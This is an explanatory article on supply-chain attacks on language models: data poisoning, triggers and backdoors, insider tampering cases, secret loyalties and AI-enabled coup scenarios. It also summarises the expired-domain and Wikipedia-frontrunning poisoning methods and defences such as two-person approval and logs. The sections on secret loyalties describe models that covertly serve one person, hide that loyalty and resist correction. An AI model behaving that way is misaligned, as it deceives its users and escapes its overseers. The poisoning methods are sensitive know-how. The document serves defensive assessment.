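# Supply-chain attacks on closed and open-weight AI models: insiders, crowdsourced data and outside contributors

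## The two pipelines and who can change what

A supply-chain attack on a language model tampers with something that goes into the model, such as the text it learns from, the code that trains it or the finished file that a user runs. The attacker acts before the victim types a question. The same thing happens in ordinary software when someone slips a few lines into a small component and every program that depends on it inherits them. Language models are harder to defend because their behaviour comes from examples rather than from a programmer's written instructions, so there is no source code to search for the added lines.

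A *closed model* stays on its developer's computers, and users send it text through a website or another service. An *open-weight model* is a file that anyone can download and run. *Write access*, the ability to change something that goes into a model, is separate from the ability to read or copy it, and a person can easily have either without the other. So an open-weight model isn't necessarily easier to tamper with because anyone can download it, or safer because anyone can inspect it.

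### From raw text to a working assistant

A developer first gathers text from web pages, code repositories, books and private suppliers, then filters out duplicates, spam and other unwanted material. Developers use many of the same sources. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects. One of them, from the Chinese research institute BAAI, named two main sources of training text: Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and the Pile, a public collection that has already been cleaned.

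The next stage is *pretraining*. The developer starts with a network whose *weights*, the numbers that determine what the model does, are random, and has it repeatedly predict the next fragment of text. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments slightly more likely next time. Every example therefore changes the weights slightly, so anyone who can add examples can indirectly change the model. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*. Pretraining takes more computing power than any other stage and produces a base model that continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

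*Post-training* turns the base model into something people can use. Staff, contractors or other models write sample answers for it to imitate. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training on their choices, called *preference data*, makes the model more likely to give answers people prefer. The developer also sets tasks that software can score, such as writing a program that must pass a test. The developer then tests the model's ability and safety and decides whether to release it.

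At release, the developer of a closed model loads the weights onto its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model uploads them to a platform such as Hugging Face, a large public library of models and datasets. In the last stage, people use the model. Their ratings may end up in the next round of post-training, and people who download an open-weight model often train it further and publish the result as a new model.

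### Degrees of openness

A developer can separately publish a model's weights, training data and pipeline, meaning the code and documentation that explain how the developer built the model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by which of the three were public as of October 2026.

The developer of a closed model doesn't publish its weights, training data or training code. Closed models include OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 and xAI's Grok 4. Open-weight models usually come with their weights but without their training data or training code. Examples are Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3 and Google's Gemma 4. A *fully open model* comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its training code. Examples are the OLMo series from the American institute Ai2, Pythia from the research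 collective EleutherAI, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. A company can have models in more than one category, as Google does by keeping Gemini closed and publishing Gemma's weights.

A few models fall in between. Spain's ALIA has an open pipeline but closed data, while Zyphra's Zamba2 has open data but a closed pipeline. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model with closed weights and open data.

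The label "fully open" deserves a little suspicion even when the developer is honest. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 is listed as fully open, although NVIDIA withholds some of the data because it has no right to redistribute it. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text, and whoever controls an address can change the content there. Fully open datasets also often contain text written by a less open model, and people reading the dataset cannot inspect that model.

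### Stolen models and altered models

Security engineers distinguish a system's *confidentiality* (outsiders cannot read its secrets) from its *integrity* (nobody has secretly altered it). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply this distinction to language models. A thief who copies a closed model's weights breaks its confidentiality, but the model still behaves as its developer intended. An attacker who plants hidden behaviour in the model breaks its integrity, even without stealing anything. Banerjee and Aarne argue that confidentiality has received some serious attention, but integrity too little.

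The finished weights of an open-weight model cannot be stolen, because the developer gives them to everyone, but the model's integrity matters just as much as a closed model's. Even if a company protects its weights perfectly from copying, that does not stop anyone from poisoning the text it trains on.

The two goals overlap. Keeping a developer's data filter secret helps protect the model's integrity, because an intruder who reads the filter can write text that gets past it. But the goals call for different checks, and *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, groups leaks of data and weights separately from manipulation of the model. The manipulation group covers changes to the training data, changes to the developer's own weights, code or settings, and models that arrive from a supplier already altered.

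An attacker who compromises a model's integrity may want either sabotage or subversion. *Sabotage* makes the model less capable, less reliable, or slower and more expensive to run. *Subversion* makes it serve someone else's interests, which requires it to keep working well enough that people still use it. Banerjee and Aarne think developers can catch sabotage fairly easily with the ordinary benchmarks they already run. Subversion varies more in how easy it is to detect. A crude political slant shows up whenever a tester asks about politics, but behaviour triggered by a particular cue may never show up in testing.

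OWASP uses "sabotage" differently, to mean any poisoning whose effects appear on ordinary inputs. A model with an obvious political slant would be "sabotaged" by OWASP's definition but "subverted" by Banerjee and Aarne's. Banerjee and Aarne's usage is better for deciding how far to trust a model, because it depends on whom the model serves.

### Poison, triggers and backdoors

*Data poisoning* means placing examples in training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Suppose a nutmeg merchant wants cooking assistants to recommend nutmeg. He posts recipes on cooking sites that include the odd phrase "grandmother's Tuesday pan" shortly before telling the cook to add nutmeg. Each of these recipes is a *poisoned example*. If enough of them get through the filters, a model may learn to associate the phrase with nutmeg, and include it when someone asks for a soup to make in grandmother's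 Tuesday pan. The phrase is the *trigger*, and the hidden behaviour, which appears only when the trigger is present, is the *backdoor*.

If the merchant had left out the phrase and praised nutmeg everywhere, he would still have poisoned the data, but he would have no backdoor, and a tester would soon notice nutmeg in the porridge. With the backdoor, the tester can ask for a thousand soups and see nothing strange. According to OWASP, backdoors are hard to find because testers mostly try normal cases and nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at its weights.

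An attacker could also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. A person with access to the developer's storage could train the nutmeg habit into a copy of the model and swap that copy for the real one. The trigger could be a circumstance, such as a request in Welsh or a question about a certain restaurant, rather than a phrase somebody types on purpose, so ordinary users could set it off without knowing.

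A *secret loyalty* is a model's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or organisation, and it may need no trigger. An assistant loyal to the merchant would look for its own chances to help him in menus, shopping lists and planting advice, and would conceal why. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat. They judged that models then lacked the awareness and independence to scheme in this way for an attacker, but expected that this could change in the near future.

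### Where the attacker stands

Zingg and colleagues classify attackers by their position relative to the developer. Their classification includes people who abuse a finished model through its inputs, without tampering with the supply chain. Three other kinds of attacker target the supply chain itself.

- The *external poisoner* has no access to the developer's systems. He publishes text where developers are likely to collect it, controls only a small fraction of the data, and does not know whether or when anyone will use it. The same class covers someone who alters a published model and passes off the copy as the original.
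- The *malicious insider* belongs to the organisation and has privileged access to some of its data, code or weights. The organisation itself is honest, so the insider has to get past its code reviews, data audits, access limits and tests before release.
- The *malicious developer* is the organisation itself. It controls everything up to release and has no internal checks to evade. It only has to fool the people outside, for instance with an agent that quietly sends its users' data back to the company.

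An attacker's position is more informative here than their motive or identity. Banerjee and Aarne sort attackers by who they are (states, insiders, terrorist organisations, and AI agents with goals of their own), but a single intelligence service could post poisoned pages, recruit an engineer, or steal an engineer's password, and each would give it different write access. With a stolen password, the service can change whatever the engineer can for as long as the password works, even though it is outside the company.

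One group of contributors does not fit neatly into any of the three classes. Contractors who rate answers, volunteers who label data and programmers whose proposed changes a project accepts are not the developer's employees. But the developer has invited their work into the model, and they know much better than the author of a web page whether it will get there. The number of such contributors depends on how the developer runs the project, and is hard to predict from whether the model is labeled "open" or "closed".

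### Who can change it and who can look

For a developer that trains its models in-house, write access and the chance to inspect fall out as follows.

| Stage | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | **Change:** staff, data suppliers and, through web pages, the public. **Inspect:** staff. | **Change:** the same people. **Inspect:** staff. | **Change:** the same people. **Inspect:** anyone, for the data that the developer publishes. |
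| Pretraining | **Change:** training staff, and authors of the outside software they use. **Inspect:** staff. | **Change:** the same people. **Inspect:** staff. | **Change:** the same people. **Inspect:** anyone can read the code and any published checkpoints; only staff see the run itself. |
| Post-training | **Change:** staff, contractors who write or rate answers, authors of outside datasets, and users whose feedback goes into training. **Inspect:** staff. | **Change:** the same people. **Inspect:** staff. | **Change:** the same people. **Inspect:** anyone, for the published data and code. |
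| Evaluation | **Change:** staff, who choose the tests and report the results. **Inspect:** staff and invited auditors; the public can test only through the service. | **Change:** staff. **Inspect:** anyone can run tests on the weights after release. | **Change:** staff. **Inspect:** anyone can run tests on the weights and read the developer's test code. |
| Release | **Change:** staff who load the weights onto the servers. **Inspect:** staff; users cannot confirm which weights answer them. | **Change:** staff who upload the official files; anyone can upload an altered copy elsewhere. **Inspect:** anyone can compare a download with the official file. | As for an open-weight model. |
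| Use | **Change:** the developer, at any time. **Inspect:** users see only the answers. | **Change:** whoever runs a copy, for that copy. **Inspect:** whoever runs a copy can examine its weights. | As for an open-weight model; users can also search the published training data. |

Until release, the same people can change all three kinds of model, because the developer publishes the weights only after training ends. The three kinds differ in who can inspect them. A stranger who downloads Qwen 3 can alter his own copy, but this doesn't change Alibaba's copy, the training data, or the copies other people downloaded from Alibaba. To reach those people, he has to persuade them to download his version instead.

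Outsiders can influence a closed model through its training data. The nutmeg merchant can do this through a cooking site that the developer's crawler visits, without an account or password from the developer. The same method works whether the company later sells access to the model or gives the weights away.

Zingg and colleagues point out that the user of a closed model can check only its behaviour, by trying prompts, running benchmarks and looking for signs that the developer has substituted another model. The user of a fully open model can also read the code, search the data, examine the weights and retrain part of the model as a rough check. These checks cannot establish whether the published data and code produced the published weights, since outsiders can rarely repeat a large training run. A developer can change the model behind a service overnight, but a downloaded model stays the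 same until the user replaces it, which means it also misses the developer's repairs unless the user downloads them.

Inspection also helps attackers. A poisoner who can read the data filter knows what his text must look like to pass it. Openness can therefore make an attack more likely to succeed without giving anyone new write access, and a fully open project faces better-informed poisoners than a company that keeps its filter private.

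### Open weights without open development

A model's published weights do not reveal whether outsiders took part in training it. Linåker and colleagues describe the usual pattern as "develop-then-release", in which a developer does the work with little outside collaboration and then publishes the model. Some organisations treat their training methods as trade secrets. Training also needs long planning and rare expertise, so even projects that welcome help may leave it to a few people. An interviewee from SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation that makes Polish-language models, said that its internal team does most of the training because few people in Poland have the necessary knowledge.

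This is decent evidence for the general pattern, but it doesn't show how any particular company works. The claim about most open models comes from Linåker and colleagues' reading of earlier research, and their sample of 14 projects is too small to show how common the pattern is. However, they chose projects in which outsiders collaborate at some stage and deliberately added community-led ones. If core teams still do most of the technical work in that sample, wide outside participation in the average corporate release would be surprising.

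There are exceptions. The BigScience workshop brought together more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organisations to build a model called BLOOM. BigCode, a collaboration on models that write software, invited AI researchers worldwide to join and placed its technical governance in community working groups, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). Marin, a more recent project, develops its models in public. Contributors propose changes and others review them, as in open-source software.

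Even in such a project, a contributor can usually propose a change but not add it to the model. A reviewer with write access accepts or rejects it. A project with a thousand contributors and a few careful reviewers may therefore let in fewer harmful changes than a company where any engineer can edit the training data unobserved. Who approves contributions and what they check matter more than who can contribute. This applies to closed developers as well, since they too may buy data, hire raters and run other people's code.

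Open weights can influence training in one way, by serving as the starting point for another model. The Bulgarian model BgGPT continues the training of Google's Gemma 2, and version 3 of Singapore's SEA-LION builds on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Anyone who could change Gemma 2 while Google was training it had some indirect write access to BgGPT and SEA-LION, and the Bulgarian and Singaporean teams had no say in who that was. An assessment of such a model has to go through the stages twice, once for the developer that released it and once for the developer of the weights it started from.

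## Assessing insiders

An employee with the right permissions can put poisoned text straight into a dataset, while an outsider has to hope the developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attack a model's integrity, though less likely than states. The threat of prosecution deters them, but those who go ahead already have access and know where the monitoring is weak.

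### Who can change what alone

An assessment of insiders starts with four things an insider could alter: the training data, the training run, the finished checkpoint and the model that answers users. For each, the developer should be able to list every account that can change it and mark those that can do so without anyone else's approval. Job titles are a poor guide to this access, because a storage administrator who has never trained a model may be able to overwrite a dataset, while a famous researcher may have no way to change the live service. The list also has to include contractors, people who can grant themselves access, and old accounts that still work.

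Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes what Chinese prosecutors call Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a company's department for AI-made short dramas. In the summer of 2024, the department moved its files to new servers and told staff that it would give up access to the old ones. A month later, Wang's password still worked on the old servers. He logged in, used administrator rights to start deleting a directory that belonged to the games department, and went home. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space to run an acquaintance's model. The command ran for seventeen hours before maintenance staff stopped it, and it removed 89 terabytes of data, including training material and the company's own models. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. Deleting a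 whole department's work is hard to miss, but the company might never have noticed if he had used the same access to change a few hundred files.

An insider who can write to the post-training data is well placed to plant a backdoor. Most of this data comes from private sources, so outsiders rarely have access to it, and an insider may be able to read the filters before adding poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less carefully than web text, because they expect attacks from the public and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. An insider who controls the filters could instead weaken them slightly and leave the poisoning to an accomplice who posts text on the web.

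Someone with control of the training run can waste computing power, spoil the results or edit the weights directly. Crude edits are easy to spot. Developers usually record the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, with each checkpoint, and random changes to the weights make it jump. Banerjee, in an essay that preceded his joint report with Aarne, warns that developers can have this evidence without looking at it, and he wouldn't be surprised if some move too fast to check.

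Someone who can swap the finished checkpoint for a poisoned copy gets around every protection on the training data. The developer can catch the swap by comparing *hashes*. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and changing even one weight changes the hash. This check is much harder during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare against.

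The people who run the live service can also swap the weights or change the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Changing the system prompt only requires editing text, with no training run. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor that somebody planted earlier.

### How publishing the weights changes the task

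The developer of a closed model has to prevent both theft and tampering for as long as the model is in use. Theft can go unnoticed for a long time. According to HK01's *前Google工程師「盜取AI商業機密」回中國創業被判監 成美國首例*, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 500 confidential files about chips and data centres to his private account between May 2022 and April 2023. A jury convicted him on 14 counts, but a judge later threw out the seven for economic espionage and sentenced him to a day less than a year for stealing trade secrets. Nothing in the case gave users of Google's models a reason to trust the answers less.

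Publishing the weights eliminates theft as a concern but makes tampering before release more serious, because everyone who downloads the model gets the altered checkpoint and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can't detect the tampering by comparing hashes, because the developer computed the official hash from the altered file, so every download matches it.

An insider's opportunity to tamper with an open-weight model ends at release, since downloaded copies stay as they are. Anyone assessing such a model therefore needs to know how well the developer controlled its staff up to that date. Insiders can still change a closed model after release, so good controls last year are only weak evidence about today's service. However, the developer of a closed model can withdraw a bad version from all its users at once.

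### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged AI training at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* quotes a statement in which ByteDance accused him of maliciously interfering with a research project in its commercial technology team. The company said that it had fired him in August and that he had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. It also dismissed as exaggerated a rumour, repeated in TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), that he had disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, and cost the company millions of dollars.

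In an internal notice the next month, ByteDance told its staff that the intern, surnamed Tian, had acted out of resentment at how his team shared out its resources, according to UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*. The company alleged that he wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack the team's training jobs. UDN also relays a press report that the code made training results swing up and down and that an internal engineering team couldn't find the cause. This is plausible, because training runs also go wrong for innocent reasons, such as faulty hardware or a bad setting, and sabotage can be mistaken for an ordinary fault. These accounts don't explain how ByteDance traced the trouble to Tian. He denied the allegation, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours about him.

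ByteDance then sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), a further 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, as Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. In October 2026 Tian, by then the founder of a start-up valued at $200 million, discussed the case with Bloomberg. ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays the interview, reports that the court found him in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages. Tian now admitted he had acted wrongly. He said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and described it as tit for tat. ByteDance did not comment.

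The award was a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had asked for. A breach of contract fits either account, so the outcome doesn't settle whether Tian tampered with code over two months or stopped a colleague's job. In both accounts, an intern could disrupt other people's training without anyone's approval, which is a serious failure of control. He didn't teach a model any hidden behaviour in either account, so the case is good evidence that junior staff at a large company could interfere with training, but poor evidence about how easily they could plant a backdoor.

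### The changes to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked about other things. xAI soon explained that, early that morning, somebody had changed the system prompt for Grok's replies on X so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and admitted that the person responsible had got around its review process, but did not name them.

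Something similar had happened in February, when users found a line in Grok's instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line, and Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, said an employee had added it without asking for approval.

Both changes altered Grok's answers without altering its weights, so comparing the weights before and after would not have revealed them. Even a thorough test of a closed model's weights therefore covers only part of what its users depend on. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers writes the system prompt itself, so it has to trust its own staff with the instructions rather than the developer's.

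Users caught both changes quickly because the odd replies were hard to miss and Grok would reveal its instructions. An instruction to favour one supplier whenever a buyer compares spare parts could go unnoticed for much longer. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock. Outsiders can object to the wording of the published prompts, but they cannot confirm that the servers use the published version.

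### Controls and how people get around them

Suppose the nutmeg merchant has a cousin on a developer's post-training team. She wants to add 300 recipes that contain the trigger phrase about grandmother's Tuesday pan.

The most direct obstacle is *two-person approval*, under which nobody can make an important change alone. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changing datasets, updating data filters and putting a model into service. The cousin now needs a colleague to accept her recipes, but the colleague may read a few, see ordinary soups and approve them. Some poisoned data would get past even a well-briefed reviewer. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, researchers told a language model exactly how the poisoning worked and what behaviour it would cause, but the model still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. Approval also fails when the reviewer is an accomplice, when a tired reviewer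 accepts everything, or when someone can bypass the process, as at xAI. AI agents now write much of the code at some laboratories, and the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code said that AI wrote everything he contributed in December 2025. This gives reviewers more to read and means that the agents' accounts also have write access.

*Separated duties* keep one person from controlling several steps in a row. If the cousin can add examples but cannot read or edit the filters, she has to guess what will pass. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing even the filters among teams, so that the people who remove spam don't know how others look for hidden messages. They concede that this slows work, may produce worse filters and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. At a small developer, one person may have to do several of these jobs. Broad administrator rights also bypass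 the divisions, which is how an engineer from the drama department could delete the games department's files.

*Tamper-evident logs* record who changed what and reveal any later edits to the record. In one common design, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone rewrites an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. They would have to rewrite every later entry as well, and a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would still expose the change. Banerjee and Aarne also propose storage that lets people write a file once but never change it.

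Logs don't stop anyone, but they deter people who expect them to be read, and they help investigators afterwards. A log shows which account or badge was used, but someone other than its owner may have used it. HK01 describes how Ding had an intern swipe his badge so that he seemed to be in the office while he was in China. An accurate log may also contain nothing that looks suspicious. The cousin's entry would show a member of the post-training team doing her job by adding 300 recipes to a cooking dataset.

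*Records of all training data* help a developer investigate a suspected problem. For each example, the developer records where it came from, when it arrived, how it was filtered or rewritten and which model wrote it, if any. Hashes taken at each stage let the developer confirm that the model trained on the same data that staff approved. If testers find that the model recommends nutmeg unusually often, the developer can look up the recipes in the training data, find out who supplied them and retrain without the suspect ones.

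Banerjee suggests that a developer could use such records more ambitiously, by running the entire training dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the data contains the trigger, the model may show the backdoor. This would take a lot of computing power, and the testers might need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for. It would also fail if the attacker had removed the poisoned examples from the record. Even with a complete record, it would miss some backdoors. Researchers have trained models to infer both the trigger and the bad behaviour from examples that contained neither.

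The fullest record would include the weights, the random settings and the batch of data at every training step. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to take an impractical amount of storage. Ordinary training also contains small random variations, so an auditor who repeats a run and gets slightly different weights can't conclude that anyone cheated. Attested training, in which protected hardware signs a record of the run, is meant to solve this problem.

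Developers can test a data filter by planting known bad examples and checking whether the filter removes them. Someone outside the team that builds the filter should choose these examples, because an insider on that team could make the filter catch the planted examples and miss any she adds herself.

These controls take time, and Banerjee and Aarne see the friction as a reason companies don't adopt more of them. A written policy is therefore weak evidence that the controls work. Test results are stronger evidence, and they recommend exercises in which security companies try to poison a developer's models and government teams attack its systems. Someone without inside access can still ask whether any one person, including the chief executive, can put new weights or a new system prompt into service alone, which the developer can answer if it has made the list of accounts.

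### What standards and laws require

The best-known security standard for AI developers deals with theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights. Level 3 covers criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 covers the most determined attacks by the most capable states. Some of the measures, such as giving fewer people access to the weights, also hinder tampering. But the nutmeg merchant's cousin needs access only to a folder of recipes, not to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent set of levels for integrity.

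Company policies have followed RAND's emphasis. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the RAND levels to set targets for preventing the theft of weights. The roadmap accompanying the 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer to addressing tampering. One of its goals is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. This monitoring is only planned, so users cannot rely on it as they could on a working control.

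California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Developers largely choose their own controls.

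The wording also leaves gaps because it covers only weights. If an insider poisons the data, the company's normal training process produces the weights, so it is hard to say that anyone modified them without permission. The change to Grok's system prompt would also fall outside this duty. Even when someone does modify the weights without permission, the developer must report the modification to the state only if it results in death or injury.

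The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more specific about insiders. It is voluntary, but signing gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to measures against insider threats, including background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, and inspections of training data for signs of tampering.

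Both texts apply to open-weight developers whose models are large enough, but their security duties largely end when the developer publishes the weights. SB 53 refers to unreleased weights, and signatories of the European code may stop the protective measures after publication. This makes sense for theft, and mostly for insider tampering too, because the insider's opportunity has passed.

Another exemption in the European code is harder to defend. Signatories don't have to apply the security commitment to a model less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but a backdoor in it could do its users just as much harm as one in a more capable model, and many organisations use models well behind the best.

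### Senior insiders and secret loyalties

Approvals and logs work only if the people in charge want them to. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review their actions. They cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and the frauds at Enron and Theranos as precedents. A junior engineer may work more closely with the data but lacks the authority to stop colleagues from asking questions. If the whole leadership takes part, the threat is a malicious developer rather than an insider.

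Such people might want a model that is secretly loyal to them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a scenario in which military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for the head of an AI project. Someone planning a coup today needs many people to go along with it, but he wouldn't if he had enough machines loyal only to him.

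*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, offers two pieces of evidence that the danger is more than hypothetical. Researchers have already trained secret loyalties into open-weight models that pass tests examining only behaviour, and a frontier model in public use systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The training experiments are the stronger evidence because they show that the technique works. The second case doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour, or that the model would act for that person in other ways.

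Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years. A secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if the attacker can train the loyalty they intend, the model can hide it, and the model has enough ability and access to act on it. He thinks developers already have the technology to meet the first condition, or nearly do. He is least sure about the second. He expects models to meet the third once they can do AI research without human help, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

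Banerjee nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than *misalignment*, in which a model develops harmful goals that nobody intended. A loyalty has a beneficiary, and there are few plausible ones. He counts about 25 high-priority people, such as leaders of hostile states and heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider is included. Testers could check a model's behaviour towards each of them. This search would miss a loyalty to an obscure client of one of those insiders, but such a loyalty would probably matter less.

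Planting a loyalty also takes work that may leave traces. Banerjee thinks it will be too hard for one researcher, so the attacker will probably instruct an automated AI researcher to do it. The developer could then watch for suspicious instructions from its staff, which are easier to understand than the reasoning of a very capable model. Defenders might also repeat the attacker's method on a test model to learn what traces it leaves, though Banerjee calls this a weak claim. Experiments on detecting such loyalties are still at an early stage. If the developer catches the attacker, it can dismiss them and retrain the model with more confidence. Misalignment, by contrast, has no culprit to remove and may recur in the next training run.

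Timing causes the attacker more trouble. If he plants the loyalty in month nine of a year's training, the last three months may erase it, unless he has also trained the model to resist correction. He would prefer to act at the end, but developers keep updating closed models after release, so there is no clear end. With open weights, the last checkpoint before publication is a fixed target, and the developer's later training can't remove a loyalty from copies that people have downloaded. Some users will train their copies further, but they won't be trying to remove a loyalty they don't know about.

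Users can also compare models from different companies. One attacker is unlikely to compromise every developer, so the answers of a model with a secret loyalty should sometimes differ from other models' answers in ways that reveal it. Banerjee doesn't expect this check to last, because he thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead and leave no comparable model.

These advantages are convincing against a lone engineer but much less so against a chief executive. Someone has to read the instructions staff give to the automated researcher, and the chief executive may decide who. Monitoring the finished model has the same weakness. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitor too. It cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier, a separate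 model that screens another model's conversations for harmful content. Banerjee isn't confident that the leading companies have the monitoring, logs and security his argument needs.

For now, a corrupt executive would probably need help from engineers, any of whom might refuse or report the plan. SB 53 gives some protection to employees who report catastrophic risks. Requiring two-person approval even for the chief executive also helps, because he would have to recruit someone before he could act. Automation weakens this protection, because if an AI that follows orders does the research, fewer people will know about the plan. Banerjee expects senior leaders to be among the last whose jobs AI takes over.

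Outsiders then have to rely on what they can test themselves. Anyone can examine an open-weight model's published weights for loyalty to any person on Banerjee's list, and repeat the search when better methods appear. If the model is closed, a malicious developer decides how much access testers get.

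## Assessing text written by the public

To judge how much harm someone without inside access could do by posting text online, an assessor needs to know how many poisoned documents in the training data it takes to change a model, how many posts it takes to get that many into the data, and whether the effect lasts until people use the model.

### How public text reaches a training set

Most of the text in open pretraining datasets comes from Common Crawl, a free web archive. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Ai2's OLMo models, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other large collections. Common Crawl saves the code behind web pages. Developers then extract the readable text, remove menus and other clutter, and filter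 what remains.

The owner of a page writes most of it, but visitors often add comments or forum posts. These are usually in the same file as the article, so a developer who collects the article collects them too. The nutmeg merchant can therefore comment on other people's recipes instead of setting up his own cooking site.

Wikipedia regularly publishes a copy of all its articles, so developers don't have to crawl the site. Almost anyone can edit an article, but volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average. Models that write software also learn from public repositories, which are shared folders of code on sites such as GitHub. A stranger needs the maintainers' approval to change a popular project, but can create a new repository and put anything in it.

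One poisoned page can therefore end up in the training data of both a closed model and an open-weight model, but outsiders can't measure either model's exposure precisely while the developers keep their sources private. Graf and colleagues warn that the largest companies' crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl or filter them differently. The best measurements come from fully open pipelines, which researchers can run for themselves.

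### Expired addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

Hundreds of papers on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could do so.

One attack exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. Maintainers do this to save storage or to avoid copyright and privacy problems. People who train on the dataset download the content from the listed addresses, sometimes years later. In the meantime, some site owners stop paying for their domain names, and anybody can buy them. The new owner then controls what later users download from those addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

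Researchers checked ten datasets of images, most of them with captions. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domain names to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each. For two of the largest, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images, a share that earlier experiments had found sufficient for some attacks. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of the domains hosting their images had lapsed. The attacker could replace an image but not its caption, because the dataset itself contains the captions.

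This attack does not affect language models trained on stored text, but it can affect those trained on text downloaded from a list of web addresses. Some fully open developers publish their data as such lists. As a defense, dataset maintainers can publish a hash of each item so that users can discard anything that has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets began doing this after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The drawback is that harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, also change the hash.

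The other attack targets Wikipedia. The software that makes Wikipedia's published copies went through the articles in a documented order, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a particular one. If he edited the article just before then, the published copy would keep his version even after volunteers repaired the live page. An edit made at a random moment would probably be undone before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues call this attack *frontrunning*. They told Wikipedia about it and proposed copying articles in random order, or waiting before each copy so that trusted editors could undo bad changes.

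At the time, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. Their prices show what data an attacker could reach, but not how much poisoned data it would take to compromise a large language model.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to express that amount as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe because an attacker who needs 0.1% of a trillion words has to write a billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The team came mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, and its pretraining experiments were the largest of their kind.

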